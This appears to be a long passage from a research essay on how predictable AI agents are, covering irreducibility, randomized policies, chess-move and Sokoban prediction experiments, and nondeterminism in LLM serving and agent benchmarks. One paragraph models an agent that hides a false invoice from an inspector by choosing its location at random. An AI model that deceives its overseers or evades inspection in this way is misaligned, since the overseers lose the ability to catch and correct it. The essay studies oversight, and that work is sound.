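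Failing to find a shortcut does not prove that none exists, and mathematicians have made only modest progress on the question. Condrey (2026), in *Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30*, proved that the central column never settles on a single colour, but left open whether it could end up in a longer repeating pattern. *Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135* (2026) shows that one kind of shortcut, a finite automaton that reads the binary digits of $n$ from last to first and then outputs the colour of the $n$th cell, would need at least 8,191 states. This rules out only small automata of that type, and the paper does not answer any of the prize questions.

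The general thesis is also unproven. Wolfram argues that a universal system, one that can imitate any other computation, can also imitate any system used to predict it, so no system can systematically reach its results sooner than it does. A universal system may still be easy to predict from a particular starting point. Zwirn and Delahaye (2011), in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, call a computation irreducible if nobody can reach its $n$th result without following roughly the same path as the step-by-step calculation, and they prove that no method can then be faster than the simulation. But *Explaining Emergence* (2023) notes that nobody had yet rigorously shown that Rule 110, a standard example related to Rule 30, meets the definition. *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy* (2013) cites work suggesting that irreducibility may depend on how one represents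 the problem.

*Mastering Uncertainty* (2025) calls the idea of irreducibility misleading, because what looks unpredictable at one level of description can be regular at another. The air molecules in a room move chaotically, yet a simple law relates the pressure, volume and temperature of the gas. Similarly, 500,025,038 of the first billion cells in Rule 30's central column are black, so a forecast of "about half" would have been very accurate. This is a good objection to the inference that nothing about an irreducible system is predictable, but it does not help an observer who needs to know the colour of one cell or the position of one molecule.

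Even if an agent's computation is irreducible, an observer can predict it by running the same steps on a faster machine. Irreducibility means that predicting the exact behaviour takes a lot of computation, with no shortcut. It is also unrelated to capability, since the cellular automaton Rule 30 appears to be irreducible but isn't good at any task.

### When the best policy needs no randomness

All the systems above are deterministic. A good agent also has no need to be random in a Markov decision process (MDP), a large class of tasks in which the agent sees the complete current state, and the probabilities of what happens next depend only on that state and the agent's action. Every finite MDP has an optimal policy that is deterministic, meaning it always takes the same action in the same state.

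The reason is that an average can't exceed the largest number in it. Suppose that in some state one action has an expected total reward of 10 and another has 6. An agent that flips a coin between them gets 8 on average, and no other mixture gets more than 10. Replacing the mixture with the better action never lowers the expected total, and the agent can do this in every state. *Geometry and Determinism of Optimal Stationary Control* (Montúfar, Ghazi-Zahedi and Ay, 2015) proves the same result geometrically. It describes a policy by how often the agent takes each action in each state. The possible combinations of these frequencies form a solid with flat faces, and the average reward is a linear function on that solid, so it reaches its maximum at a corner, which corresponds to a deterministic policy.

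The theorem still holds if the environment is random. An optimal agent can also be random, because it loses nothing by choosing at random between equally good actions. Littman (1994), in *Markov Games as a Framework for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, points out that games in which players take turns, such as backgammon, also have a deterministic policy that does at least as well as any random one. Chess is another such game, so a perfect player could in principle publish its reply to every position in advance and still get the best result it could guarantee.

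### When a predictor can exploit the agent

In rock-paper-scissors, where both players move at once, a player with a deterministic policy loses every round to an opponent who has been told the policy or worked it out, however elaborate it is. Choosing randomly but unevenly reduces the losses without eliminating them. If a player chooses rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, an opponent who always plays paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter. With one point for a win and minus one for a loss, the opponent gains 0.25 points per round on average.

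Only playing all three moves with equal probability leaves an opponent nothing to exploit. Every reply then wins, loses and draws a third of the time each, for an average payoff of zero. If both players do this, neither can gain by changing strategy, so the pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium. The policy entropy is $\log_2 3 \approx 1.585$ bits per move, the maximum for three options, and no predictor can expect to guess more than a third of the moves without access to the random draw.

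The equal mixture protects the player, but it isn't always the best way to win. Against someone who always plays rock, it averages zero, while paper wins every time. Littman calls a policy optimal if it does as well as possible against the opponent who is worst for it. Using a simple football game on a 4-by-5 grid, he trained two agents with an ordinary learning method that looks for deterministic policies and two with a method that allows random ones. All four won over 99% of their games against an opponent that moved at random. Against an opponent that followed simple hand-written rules, a deterministic agent did best, winning 76%.

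Littman then froze each agent and trained a new challenger to beat it. The two deterministic agents won no games. The two that could randomize won 35.0% and 37.5%, below the 50% that a perfect policy would guarantee, probably because their training had not finished. One of the deterministic agents had been the strongest player against a different opponent, so it needed randomness only when an opponent had learned to exploit it.

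How much randomness a player needs depends on how much computation the opponent can do. *Repeated Matching Pennies with Limited Randomness* (Budinich and Fortnow, 2011) studies a game in which two players each show heads or tails. One player wins if the coins match, and the other wins if they differ. In equilibrium, each player uses one fair coin flip per round. If a player has only 80 flips for 100 rounds, uses them in the first 80, and then follows a fixed rule, an opponent who knows the rule wins about 40 of the first 80 rounds and all of the last 20.

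Spreading the 80 flips over the whole game doesn't help against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The opponent lists all $2^{80}$ sequences the player might produce, crosses out those that don't fit the moves so far, and bets each round on the most common next move among the remaining sequences. Budinich and Fortnow prove that this strategy wins at least 60 rounds on average.

But $2^{80}$ is about $10^{24}$, too many sequences for most opponents to list. A pseudorandom generator is a deterministic program that stretches a short secret number, the seed, into a long sequence that no efficient program can distinguish from coin flips. Budinich and Fortnow show that players with realistic limits on computing time can reach an approximate equilibrium with a small number of true coin flips if and only if one-way functions exist. These are functions that are easy to compute but hard to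 reverse, and much of modern cryptography also assumes they exist. *When Can Limited Randomness Be Used in Repeated Games?* (2015) shows that if pseudorandom generators don't exist, other repeated games in which one player's gain is the other's loss also require randomness that grows with the number of rounds.

### When the agent can't tell where it is

An agent without opponents may also do better by acting at random if it can't see the whole state and has no memory. Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan give an example in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*, with two states that look identical to the agent. In each state one of two actions is right. The right action earns a reward of, say, 1 and moves the agent to the other state, where the other action is right. The wrong action earns -1 and leaves the agent where it is. An agent that always takes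 the same action earns 1 at most once and then loses 1 on every later step, while an agent that chooses by flipping a coin averages zero.

An agent that alternates between the two actions does better than both. At worst, it loses 1 on the first step and then earns 1 on every later step. It is completely predictable. It needs to remember only its last action, and randomness was a poor substitute for that memory.

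Montúfar and colleagues describe a maze in which two cells look the same, but the agent must go east in one and west in the other. An agent without memory has to choose between the two directions at random, because if it always makes the same choice, it loops forever and never reaches the reward. The amount of randomness it needs depends on how many situations look alike. *The Geometry of Memoryless Stochastic Policy Optimization in Infinite-Horizon POMDPs* (2021) proves that a memoryless agent never has to randomize when its observation can come from only one state. *Periodic agent-state based Q-learning for POMDPs* (2024) gives an example with three states that the agent can't tell apart. The best fixed policy there takes one of the two actions about 39% of the time, which gives an entropy of about 0.96 bits, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin.

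An agent that can remember everything it has seen and done can work out how likely each hidden state is and treat those probabilities as its state. The problem then becomes an MDP again, and a deterministic policy can be optimal. This kind of randomness should become less useful as agents' memories improve, although tracking the probabilities can take a lot of computation.

### Unpredictable to whom

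High capability alone does not require an agent to act at random. For example, an agent that fixes software bugs and keeps a full record of its actions has no opponent who gains by guessing its next command. Its best policy may be too complicated for a person to predict, but the agent gains nothing from being unpredictable.

*more on predicting agents* suggests judging two agents' relative intelligence by whether one can predict the other. In its example, an agent acts according to a polynomial, and a predictor succeeds only if it can represent polynomials at least as complex. As a commenter points out, nothing could then be smarter than a random number generator, such as the coin-flipping agent. The essay is more convincing about conflict, where an agent has a clear advantage if it can predict its rival but its rival can't predict it.

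Even in a conflict, the agent only has to be unpredictable to its opponent. A company that runs a poker program could give an auditor a copy of the program and its secret seed. The auditor could then reproduce every decision from the same cards and bets, while the other players could not. An auditor without the seed could still check how often the program bluffs.

This arrangement stops working if the agent's opponent is the person overseeing it. Suppose an agent wants to get one false invoice past an inspector who has time to check only one invoice in three. If the agent always puts it in the same place, the inspector will learn where to look. The best policy for both is to choose a place at random, and the inspector then catches the false invoice a third of the time.

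## Experiments on predicting moves in games and simulated tasks

Chess players have ratings that measure their strength, and the rules limit them to a short list of legal moves in each position. Researchers can therefore count how often a predictor names the move a player made, and compare its accuracy on weak and strong players. They also have plenty of data, because the chess website Lichess publishes its users' games with the players' ratings and clock times.

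### Predicting human chess moves

In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues (2020) introduced Maia, a family of nine neural networks that predict human chess moves. They sorted Lichess games into bands of 100 rating points, from 1100 to 1900, and trained one network on 12 million games from each band. The average Lichess rating was 1525, and about a tenth of players were rated above 2000. Each network takes a position and the 12 turns before it (six per player), gives every legal move a probability, and predicts the most likely one.

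The researchers tested the networks on 10,000 other games from each band. They left out the first ten half-moves, which players often know by heart, and any move by a player with less than 30 seconds left. The network trained on players in the 1100s reached its highest match accuracy, 50.8%, on players in the 1200s. The best scores for the networks trained at 1300, 1500, 1700 and 1900 were 51.8%, 52.2%, 52.7% and 52.9%, each on players at or slightly above the network's own level. Accuracy fell as the gap between the network's level and the players' level grew. It was lowest, at 46%, when the 1900 network predicted the moves of players in the 1100s.

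Chess engines did worse, although they play far better than the people they were predicting. Stockfish matched at most about 41% of moves in any band, and the best version of Leela, an open-source program that learned by playing against itself, reached 46%. According to the Deep Blue argument, a weaker player can't fully predict a stronger one, but prediction can evidently be poor in the other direction too. Engines look for the best move, and people often play something else. Even Maia's accuracy fell by 5 to 10 points when the researchers let it search ahead.

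Later models have predicted human moves more accurately than Maia. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, trained a model called Allie on 91 million games, much like a language model but with moves instead of words. On 884,049 positions, Allie matched 55.7% of the human moves, compared with 51.6% for a baseline that used the Maia network closest to the player's rating. GPT-3.5, a general language model not built to play chess, matched 53.7%. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, then matched 57.1% on the same positions with Maia-3.

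Much of the improvement seems to come from information about the player. Maia-3 takes the previous seven positions as input, and its accuracy is substantially lower without them, even though they rarely affect which move is best. *Otter* (Kumar S, 2026) reports that adding recent moves and clock times to a predictor raised its accuracy from 47.6% to 55.2%. This may overstate the benefit, because the version without them was weak.

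It's unclear how much further accuracy can rise. The largest Maia-3 network has about 16 times as many parameters as the smallest but is only 1.7 points more accurate. Johnson (2026), in *ChessMimic*, points out that the same player may choose different moves in the same position on different days, which no model of this kind could predict. But Johnson also cites research in which 100 games were enough to identify a player among thousands. People therefore have habits that a rating doesn't capture, and a model with information about the individual player should do better.

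The predictors are much better at narrowing down the options. The human move is among Otter's top five predictions 91% of the time. This resembles the weak predictability discussed earlier, although here an observer who ruled out all other moves would be wrong 9% of the time.

### Whether stronger players are easier to predict

Stronger players are easier to match, at least up to a rating of about 2000. Otter's results show this most clearly, because Kumar S tested it on 100,000 positions from each rating band:

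| Player's rating | Moves matched | Training games between players in this band |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1100 | 49.5% | 14.3 million |
| 1100–1199 | 53.5% | 4.2 million |
| 1200–1299 | 54.6% | 5.3 million |
| 1300–1399 | 55.2% | 6.3 million |
| 1400–1499 | 55.3% | 7.0 million |
| 1500–1599 | 55.4% | 7.9 million |
| 1600–1699 | 56.6% | 7.7 million |
| 1700–1799 | 56.5% | 7.2 million |
| 1800–1899 | 56.9% | 6.0 million |
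| 1900–1999 | 57.4% | 4.3 million |
| 2000 and above | 56.8% | 7.5 million |

About half of the rise comes between the two lowest bands. The lowest band is also much wider than 100 points, so its players are a more mixed group. The same is true of the highest band, which runs from club players to titled ones, and Kumar S gives this as the reason for the small drop at the top. *Maia-2* (2024), which describes a single network for all ratings, reported a similar pattern, with accuracy of 51.7% for players rated up to 1600, 54.2% from 1600 to 2000, and 53.9% above 2000. In *UniMaia*, Siu and Istead (2026) tested their own predictor on Allie's positions and also found that accuracy generally rose with both players' ratings.

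The amount of training data does not explain why accuracy rises with player rating. Otter was trained on far more games from players below 1100 than from any other group, yet it predicted their moves least accurately. It had about as many games from players in the 1100s as from those in the 1900s, but it matched the stronger group's moves 3.8 percentage points more often. Maia's accuracy also rose with rating, although every network was trained on the same number of games.

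Stronger players are probably easier to predict mainly because they agree more about what to play. McIlroy-Young and colleagues found that every predictor they compared did better when the best move was much better than the second best, as when a player has to recapture a piece. Accuracy also tended to be higher when the person played a good move, which strong players do more often. Results from Stockfish support this explanation, since the engine is designed to find good moves rather than human ones. At a search depth of 15, it matched the moves of players rated in the 1900s about 5 percentage points more often than those of players rated in the 1100s.

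Stockfish at depth 15 and the strongest Leela version in the study chose the same move in only 47% of positions. Many positions have several good moves, which is one reason Monroe and colleagues give for why no network could get close to 100% accuracy in predicting Leela's own moves. The other is that Leela's training games involve randomness. The rise in accuracy among human players therefore can't be extended to superhuman ones.

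Knowledge of openings probably explains little of why stronger players are easier to predict. Maia's accuracy rose with rating even though the test left out each player's first five moves. Strong players often know an opening much further than that, so the test may still have included memorized moves. But Kumar S kept the openings in, and they were the hardest part of the game to predict. Otter matched 52.5% of moves in the first 30 half-moves, 55.8% in the next 50 and 62.5% after that. A memorized move is easy to predict only if the predictor knows which opening the player has memorized.

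The phase of the game could also affect the comparison. If stronger players' games reach the endgame more often, more of their moves come from the phase that is easiest to predict, which would raise accuracy even if no single decision were more predictable. By Otter's figures, however, moving a tenth of the positions from the opening to the endgame would raise accuracy by only about one point.

*Predicting Human Chess Moves* (Zhong, Huang and Greenberg, 2025) found, by contrast, that novices and experts were the hardest players to predict. Its simple models predicted each move from the previous four, without access to the board, and were least accurate around the 50th half-move. The researchers attribute the poor results to the players rather than the models. This is doubtful, because a model that doesn't know where the pieces are can't tell which moves are good, so it can't benefit from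 experts' tendency to find them. A better explanation is that skill makes players easier to predict only if the predictor can recognize good moves.

### The few moves that decide a game

Allie also shows that a model can predict most of a player's moves and still play much worse than that player. Zhang and colleagues put several versions of Allie on Lichess, and these versions played 7,483 games against people. The basic version drew each move at random from its forecast of what a human of the opponent's strength would play, much as the imaginary player RandomBlue draws its moves from a spectator's forecast of Deep Blue. Against opponents rated around 2500, it performed like a player rated 2136.

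A version that also searched ahead, for longer in positions where a human would think for longer, performed at a rating of 2528 against the same level of opposition. But it matched 55.9% of human moves across the whole test set, only 0.2 points more than the basic version. Search improved matching mainly for players rated 2300 and above, so the average understates its benefit for them. Randomness in its choice of moves also weakened the basic version somewhat, but a version that always played the most likely move for a 2500-rated player still reached only 2260. Match accuracy counts every move equally, so the few moves that separate an expert from a grandmaster barely affect it.

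Kumar S reports that Otter systematically underestimates how often people blunder, because blunders are rare and the sensible move is usually the safer guess. Yet blunders are the moves that someone supervising a player would most want to be warned about.

The result of a game isn't necessarily easier to predict than its moves. A spectator can be confident that Kasparov will beat an amateur, but Lichess usually pairs players of similar strength, which makes the winner harder to predict. Johnson trained a separate model to forecast the winner using the position, the ratings and the clocks. It scored 0.78, meaning that, given one position that led to a win and one that led to a loss, it ranked the winning position higher roughly 78% of the time. Guessing would score 0.5.

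### Predicting agents that plan

A predictor may be able to use the computation behind an artificial agent's decisions, which no human chess player can provide. *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Chung, Niekum and Krueger, 2024) tested how much this helps in Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the agent must push four boxes onto four targets. The agent can't pull the boxes, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable.

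The experiments used four trained agents. MuZero and Thinker plan explicitly by trying out sequences of actions in a learned world model before they act. MuZero uses a fixed search procedure, while Thinker learns how to search. DRC has no world model, but it behaves as if it plans, and it plays better when it has more time to compute. IMPALA does not plan. All four always took their highest-rated action, so they made no random choices.

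For each agent, the researchers trained a neural network on up to 50,000 recorded steps to predict the next five actions. A prediction counted as correct only if all five were right. Given only the current state and action, the network predicted MuZero correctly 40% of the time. Accuracy rose to 87% when the network also received the sequence of actions that MuZero had examined most often in its search. If errors on each action were independent, accuracy per action would have risen from about 83% to 97%. Thinker's plans helped about as much, while the internal activations of DRC and IMPALA improved accuracy only moderately.

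MuZero's plan is presumably so informative because the search that produces it also chooses the action. MuZero may still depart from the plan, since it searches again at every step.

The other method was to run a copy of the agent in a learned world model and see what it did. Chung and colleagues tried this with DRC and IMPALA, and it worked even better than reading the plans of MuZero and Thinker, because the world model was almost identical to the real game. They then made the game harder to model by shrinking the world model, replacing a quarter of the agent's actions with doing nothing, or showing the agent's position up to one square away from where it really was. These changes generally hurt action predictions based on simulation more than those based on plans. In a faulty simulation, an agent may face situations it never met in training and act differently than it would in the real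 game.

Another prediction target was whether the agent would step on a particular blue tile within five steps. The internal activations of DRC and IMPALA did not help to predict this, probably because the tile had no effect on the reward, so those agents had no reason to keep track of it. If an agent is indifferent to something its owner cares about, its internal state may likewise contain little warning of side effects on that thing.

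The experiment compares agents with different designs, so it can't isolate the effect of capability. But Thinker solved the most puzzles, and its behavior was easier to predict from its plans than IMPALA's behavior was from IMPALA's activations. So an agent can be both more capable and more predictable than another if the predictor can read the agent's plan.

### People predicting a human and an AI

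Most people who supervise an agent can only watch what it does. In *Human control redressed*, Kandul, Micheli and colleagues (2023) asked 119 students to predict the results of a video game in which the pilot must land a spacecraft between two flags. The students first played 30 rounds and landed safely 10.5% of the time. They then watched the first half to three-quarters of 40 recorded landing attempts, 20 by a human and 20 by a neural network, and guessed whether each would succeed. They could earn money for correct guesses but did not find out during the task whether they were right.

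The human and AI recordings had the same success rate, so neither pilot was more capable in the landings the students saw. The students were still about 9 points worse at predicting the AI. Among those who knew which pilot they were watching, the results were:

| | AI pilot | Human pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Successful landings predicted correctly | 61.6% | 69.8% |
| Failed landings predicted correctly | 54.2% | 65.9% |

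The students who did not know showed a similar gap, so the gap came from how the pilots flew, not what the students believed about AI. People usually steadied the craft above the landing pad before descending. The AI tended to come down outside the flags and slide along the ground between them.

Kandul and colleagues compare the results with the 50% that random guessing would score, but a student who always guessed "success" would have been right 60% of the time, because 60% of the recorded landings were successful. When successful and failed landings are weighted in that proportion, the students were right about 59% of the time for the AI and 68% for the human. They could tell good AI landings from bad ones to some extent, but not well enough to beat always guessing "success".

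The students also didn't notice that they were worse at predicting the AI. They estimated that they had guessed right about the same number of times for both pilots. Students who were better at the game were no better at predicting either pilot, but they were more confident. Training supervisors to do a task themselves may therefore make them more confident in their forecasts but no more accurate.

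Since the two pilots were equally successful, the gap is evidence that an unfamiliar way of working can make an agent hard to predict even when it is no more capable than a human. The gap may not last, because the people predicting were novices who had never seen this AI play. Supervisors who found out how each landing ended might soon learn how it tends to fly.

### Where games differ from open-ended work

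A chess predictor can give a probability to every legal move. A coding agent can write any command, including one its predictor has never seen, so there is no complete list of options to narrow down to five. Maia also learned from millions of games played under the same rules by the same sort of people. Someone who deploys a new agent in their company starts with almost no record of how it behaves there, and the developer may replace the underlying model within months.

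The main reason strong chess players are easier to match may not apply to AI agents either. Chess has one goal, and good players converge on a move when it is clearly best. But there are many good ways to write a report or design a website, so a better agent may have more acceptable options. The chess results suggest that such an agent will be easiest to predict at steps with one obviously right choice, such as opening the file named in an error message.

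Open-ended tasks are also longer. If errors were independent, the predictor that had access to MuZero's plans got about 97% of single actions right, and at that rate it would get every action right in a 100-action run only about 6% of the time. It also had to predict only five actions ahead, in puzzles whose rules never changed.

Finally, none of these experiments tested whether people can predict side effects that they have to think of themselves. A Sokoban agent can't affect anything outside the puzzle, and the students watching the spacecraft had to predict only whether it would land. A coding agent, by contrast, can delete a database while completing its task, and someone can predict that only if they first think of the possibility.

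## Where differences between identical runs come from

The Sokoban agents always took their highest-rated action, so two copies of the same agent in the same puzzle would make the same moves. Agents built on language models are much less repeatable. Two runs with the same model, scaffold and task can differ because the computer draws tokens at random, the server rounds its arithmetic differently, a tool returns a different result, or other people and programs are using the same systems.

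### Random draws

At normal temperatures, random token sampling usually makes two runs diverge almost immediately. Bjarnason and colleagues compared pairs of runs in their minimal scaffold. For DeepSWE-preview, the median pair first differed at token 5 at temperature 1 and at token 56 at temperature 0. For Qwen3-32B, the median rose from token 9 to token 32.

Anyone who runs a model on their own machines can remove this source of variation by setting the temperature to 0, or by keeping it higher and fixing the seed from which the computer generates its draws. With the same seed and the same token probabilities, the model writes the same text every time. But the probabilities can change slightly between runs.

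### How server load changes the text

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Horace He, Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025) traces these changes to how busy the server is.

Differences between identical runs start with addition. Computers store numbers to a limited precision and round after each operation, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in BF16, a 16-bit number format that language models commonly use. In BF16, the next number after 1 is about 1.0078. If the computer adds 0.0016 and 0.0027 first, it gets 0.0043, which is more than half of that gap, so adding 1 gives 1.0078. If it starts with 1 and adds the two small numbers one at a time, each sum rounds back to 1. Thinking Machines Lab added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals.

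The order of the additions depends on the batch size. A server handles several users' requests in a batch, and the GPU (the processor that does the arithmetic) divides the work among its cores in whatever way is fastest for a batch of that size. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a GPU that has two cores and must add four numbers for each request. With one request, each core adds two of the numbers and the GPU combines the results, which gives (a+b)+(c+d). With four requests, both cores are busy anyway, so one core adds all four numbers of a request in sequence, which gives ((a+b)+c)+d.

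Batch size depends on how many other people are using the server. If the same requests arrived together in the same way, the server would produce identical outputs. But a single user can't see or control the other requests, so the result looks random to them. Some changes in load make no difference. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, a 2026 paper on checking a model's outputs by recomputing them, found groups of batch sizes that gave identical results.

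Finally, a tiny numerical change can alter the text when two tokens are nearly tied. In one example from Yuan and colleagues, the model's next word was either "know" or "have". In one run, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In the other, "have" was ahead by 46.65% to 46.64%, so the two answers diverged at temperature 0. This shift of several percentage points corresponds to a change of only about 0.125 in the difference between the two tokens' scores, which is a single rounding step for BF16 numbers between 16 and 32.

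Thinking Machines Lab points out that repeating the same matrix multiplication on a GPU gives exactly the same result each time, and that the operations a model normally uses to produce text don't depend on which GPU core finishes first. Many people had blamed the differences between runs on cores finishing in an unpredictable order and the GPU adding up their results as they arrive. Yuan and colleagues had favoured this older explanation, but their experiments fit the newer one at least as well, because they varied the batch size, the number of GPUs and the type of GPU, all of which can change how the work is divided.

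### How far the runs drift apart

Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature 0. The model gave 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 began with the same 102 tokens. They first differed at token 103, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". A prediction of that token would almost always have been right, but no prediction of the whole answer could have been right more than 7.8% of the time.

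Gond, Kamath and colleagues (*LLM-42*, 2026) found the same pattern over many prompts. They ran 350 requests one at a time, then again on a server receiving six requests per second, and compared the first 512 tokens of each answer. The two answers to a request often matched for hundreds of tokens, but after the first difference, most stopped matching almost immediately. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the divergence because it matches tokens by position. One extra word shifts everything after it, even if the rest of both answers means much the same thing.

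Higher precision makes near-ties less likely to flip. Yuan and colleagues ran a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model (one that writes out its reasoning before it answers) on 500 mathematics problems, using 12 combinations of hardware and batch size at temperature 0. Over 90% of the problems produced at least two different texts in BF16, a 16-bit format, compared with only 2.2% in 32-bit arithmetic. But 32-bit arithmetic takes about twice as much memory and time. Storing the model in 16 bits and converting each part to 32 bits just before using it took 34% less memory than using 32 bits throughout, and kept the share of problems with differing texts below 3.4%.

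### Making a server repeatable

Thinking Machines Lab's remedy is batch invariance, which means adding the numbers for each request in the same order whatever the batch size. Only three kinds of operation in the model need changing, because the others don't add up long lists of numbers. The hardest to change is attention, which combines information from all the earlier tokens. A GPU might divide 1,000 earlier tokens into four groups of 250 to keep its cores busy, but the number of groups depends on how much other work it has. The batch-invariant version always uses groups of 256, so it divides the 1,000 tokens into three full groups and one of 232, regardless of the other requests.

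With these changes, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical, but the server ran more slowly. In a separate test with a smaller model, the standard server took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 short answers. The repeatable one took 55 seconds, or 42 seconds with a better attention program.

Two widely used open-source serving programs, SGLang and vLLM, have since added repeatable modes. According to its documentation, vLLM's mode may be slower and is still under active development. Gond and colleagues found that a server running SGLang produced 931 tokens per second for 11 ordinary requests, but only 415 when one of the 11 needed a repeatable answer, because the whole batch had to use the slower programs.

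Several newer methods avoid most of this cost:

- Gond and colleagues generate text at full speed, recompute it in blocks of a fixed size, and go back to the last matching token if the two versions disagree. More than half of the requests never need to go back.
- Zhao and colleagues process each prompt alone, then fill the batch with dummy requests so that it always has the same size. This produced 15% to 324% more text per second than vLLM's batch-invariant mode. It works badly on a quiet server, where most of the batch is padding.
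- Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, observe that many fast GPU programs are already batch-invariant, and that the differences arise when the server switches between programs as the batch changes. Detent fixes the choice in advance to suit the expected traffic. It took 4% to 17% longer per token than a standard server, while the modes built into SGLang and vLLM took between 1.67 and 10.3 times as long.

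Xin and colleagues also made 45,184 comparisons between repeated outputs of a small Llama model and found no differences. So speed is no longer a good reason to accept numerical variation, at least for people who run open models themselves. Users of a hosted model depend on what the provider offers. The guarantees are also narrow. Zhao and colleagues say theirs does not cover changes in hardware, software version, number format or the number of GPUs sharing the model.

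### Tools and environments

Even a perfectly repeatable model can act differently if its inputs change. *The Token Not Taken* (2026), a paper on randomness in agents, lists live databases, search indexes, file systems, clocks, outside services and human replies as inputs that can change between runs. It argues that a second run is the same experiment only if the researcher freezes or replays these inputs. For example, an agent that searches the web for an error message today may find a forum post that did not exist yesterday.

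Differences can also come from the computer the agent works on. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes tests of one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks. Anthropic tried six settings, from strict enforcement of each task's recommended limits on memory and processing power to no limits. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no limits than with strict enforcement.

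Part of the reason is that fewer runs crashed, as the infrastructure error rate fell from 5.8% to 0.5%. However, tripling the limits removed most of the crashes without clearly affecting the success rate, because most of the crashed runs would have failed anyway. Beyond that point, the extra resources let the agent solve tasks in ways that had been impossible. In a statistics task, for example, some models start by installing a large set of standard packages. With tight limits, the computer runs out of memory before they have written any code, while a model that writes the mathematics from scratch can still succeed.

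These differences come from different settings, but they look like differences between identical runs to anyone who doesn't know how much memory their provider has allotted that day. Terminal-Bench has since used Anthropic's method to set the limits for version 4.0, which has fewer timeouts and errors than version 3.0.

Environments also change over months as other people update the software that a task relies on. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re list this drift among several kinds of defect in agent benchmarks. They found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. Repairing them raised agents' scores by up to 12 points but barely changed the ranking of the 19 agents tested.

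Researchers can isolate the model's share of the variation by replacing the real environment with a simulated one. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) gave its agents ten simulated tools, such as a calendar and an email account, that always return the same output for the same input. Any difference between runs must therefore start with the model.

### Other users and agents

Unrelated requests from other people on the same server can change an agent's output. Xin and colleagues measured this by giving a Qwen model the same 1,319 school mathematics problems at temperature 0 under three levels of load: eight problems at a time, 64 at a time, and all at once. On a standard server, the load changed the text for 790 problems, so the exact text was hard to predict without knowing the load. The final answer changed for only 33 problems, and the share of correct answers stayed between 93.7% and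 94.0%.

Busy servers are also slower, which can cause an agent to fail a task that has a time limit. Anthropic noticed that success rates varied with the time of day, probably for this reason, but did not measure the effect.

Agents that share an environment can affect one another more directly. If two agents are booking flights, one may take the last seat before the other gets to it. If they are editing the same program, one may move a function after the other has read the code. Making the language model repeatable doesn't prevent these differences, because the affected agent is responding to a different situation.

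*LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (2026), a paper on using language models in business procedures, argues that differences between two trajectories are harmless if both leave the system in the same relevant state. By that standard, 757 of the 790 changed texts in the mathematics test were harmless.

### 60,000 runs of coding agents

An agent makes many decisions in a row, so small differences have more chances to matter than they do in a single answer. Bjarnason and colleagues tested twelve combinations of model, scaffold and temperature in a total of 60,000 runs, which averaged about 31 tool calls each. The median pair of runs diverged within the first 1% of the trajectory.

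This affected which tasks they solved. At temperature 1, where some variation is expected, DeepSWE-preview solved 52.9% of tasks at least once in five attempts (pass@5) and 15.5% in all five (pass^5). But the largest benefit from retrying came at temperature 0. Devstral-2, a coding model from Mistral, solved 35.4% of tasks per attempt in the R2E-Gym scaffold and about 60% with five attempts. The researchers ran it on Mistral's servers, so they couldn't control the load.

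The study can't show how much of the variation at temperature 0 came from rounding and how much from tools and timing. Separating them would require more runs on a batch-invariant server.

In the Django case described earlier, two runs at temperature 0 diverged at token 94, where the first continued with "search" and the second with "check". Those words mean nearly the same thing here, so their probabilities could easily have been almost equal. But the second agent then searched more widely, studied the code more carefully, and solved the task that the first one failed.

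Bjarnason and colleagues conclude that the difference at token 94 led to the opposite outcomes. This is plausible, but one pair of runs isn't enough to establish it. The first agent guessed the right file but inserted the method at the wrong point in it. That mistake may have depended on a later near-tie that had little to do with the choice between "search" and "check". To find out, someone would have to restart the agent many times from each version of token 94 and compare the success rates.

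### Why the average is steadier than the runs

A benchmark score can be stable even if individual results are close to random, because good and bad luck on different tasks mostly cancel out. If an agent solves task $i$ with probability $p_i$, and luck on one task is independent of luck on the others, the standard deviation of its score over $N$ tasks is

$$\sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i(1-p_i)}$$

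Suppose every task is a coin flip for the agent. On one task, the standard deviation of its score is 50 percentage points, because the result is either 0% or 100%. On 500 tasks, it is $50/\sqrt{500} \approx 2.2$ points. Nobody could predict which tasks the agent would solve, but its score would fall between about 45.6% and 54.4% in 95 out of 100 passes.

Real agents vary less than that. The standard deviations in the Bjarnason study ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points. Tasks that an agent always or never solves add nothing to this variation, and there are usually many of them. *ContractBench* (2026), which tests agents at temperature 0 with a simulated clock, found that eight of its 33 tasks caused most of the variation between runs. On the other 25, repeated runs nearly always gave the same result. Most of the unstable tasks required the agent to decide when to act before a time limit expired.

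Smaller benchmarks are much noisier. *EnvPilot* (2026) reports three runs of a software-setup agent on 112 tasks at temperature 0. The agent solved 84, 78 and 87 of them, so its score ranged from 69.6% to 77.7%. In Yuan and colleagues' tests on a 30-problem mathematics competition, changing only the hardware and batch size gave one model's score a standard deviation of about 9 points, roughly the same standard deviation as flipping a coin for each problem.

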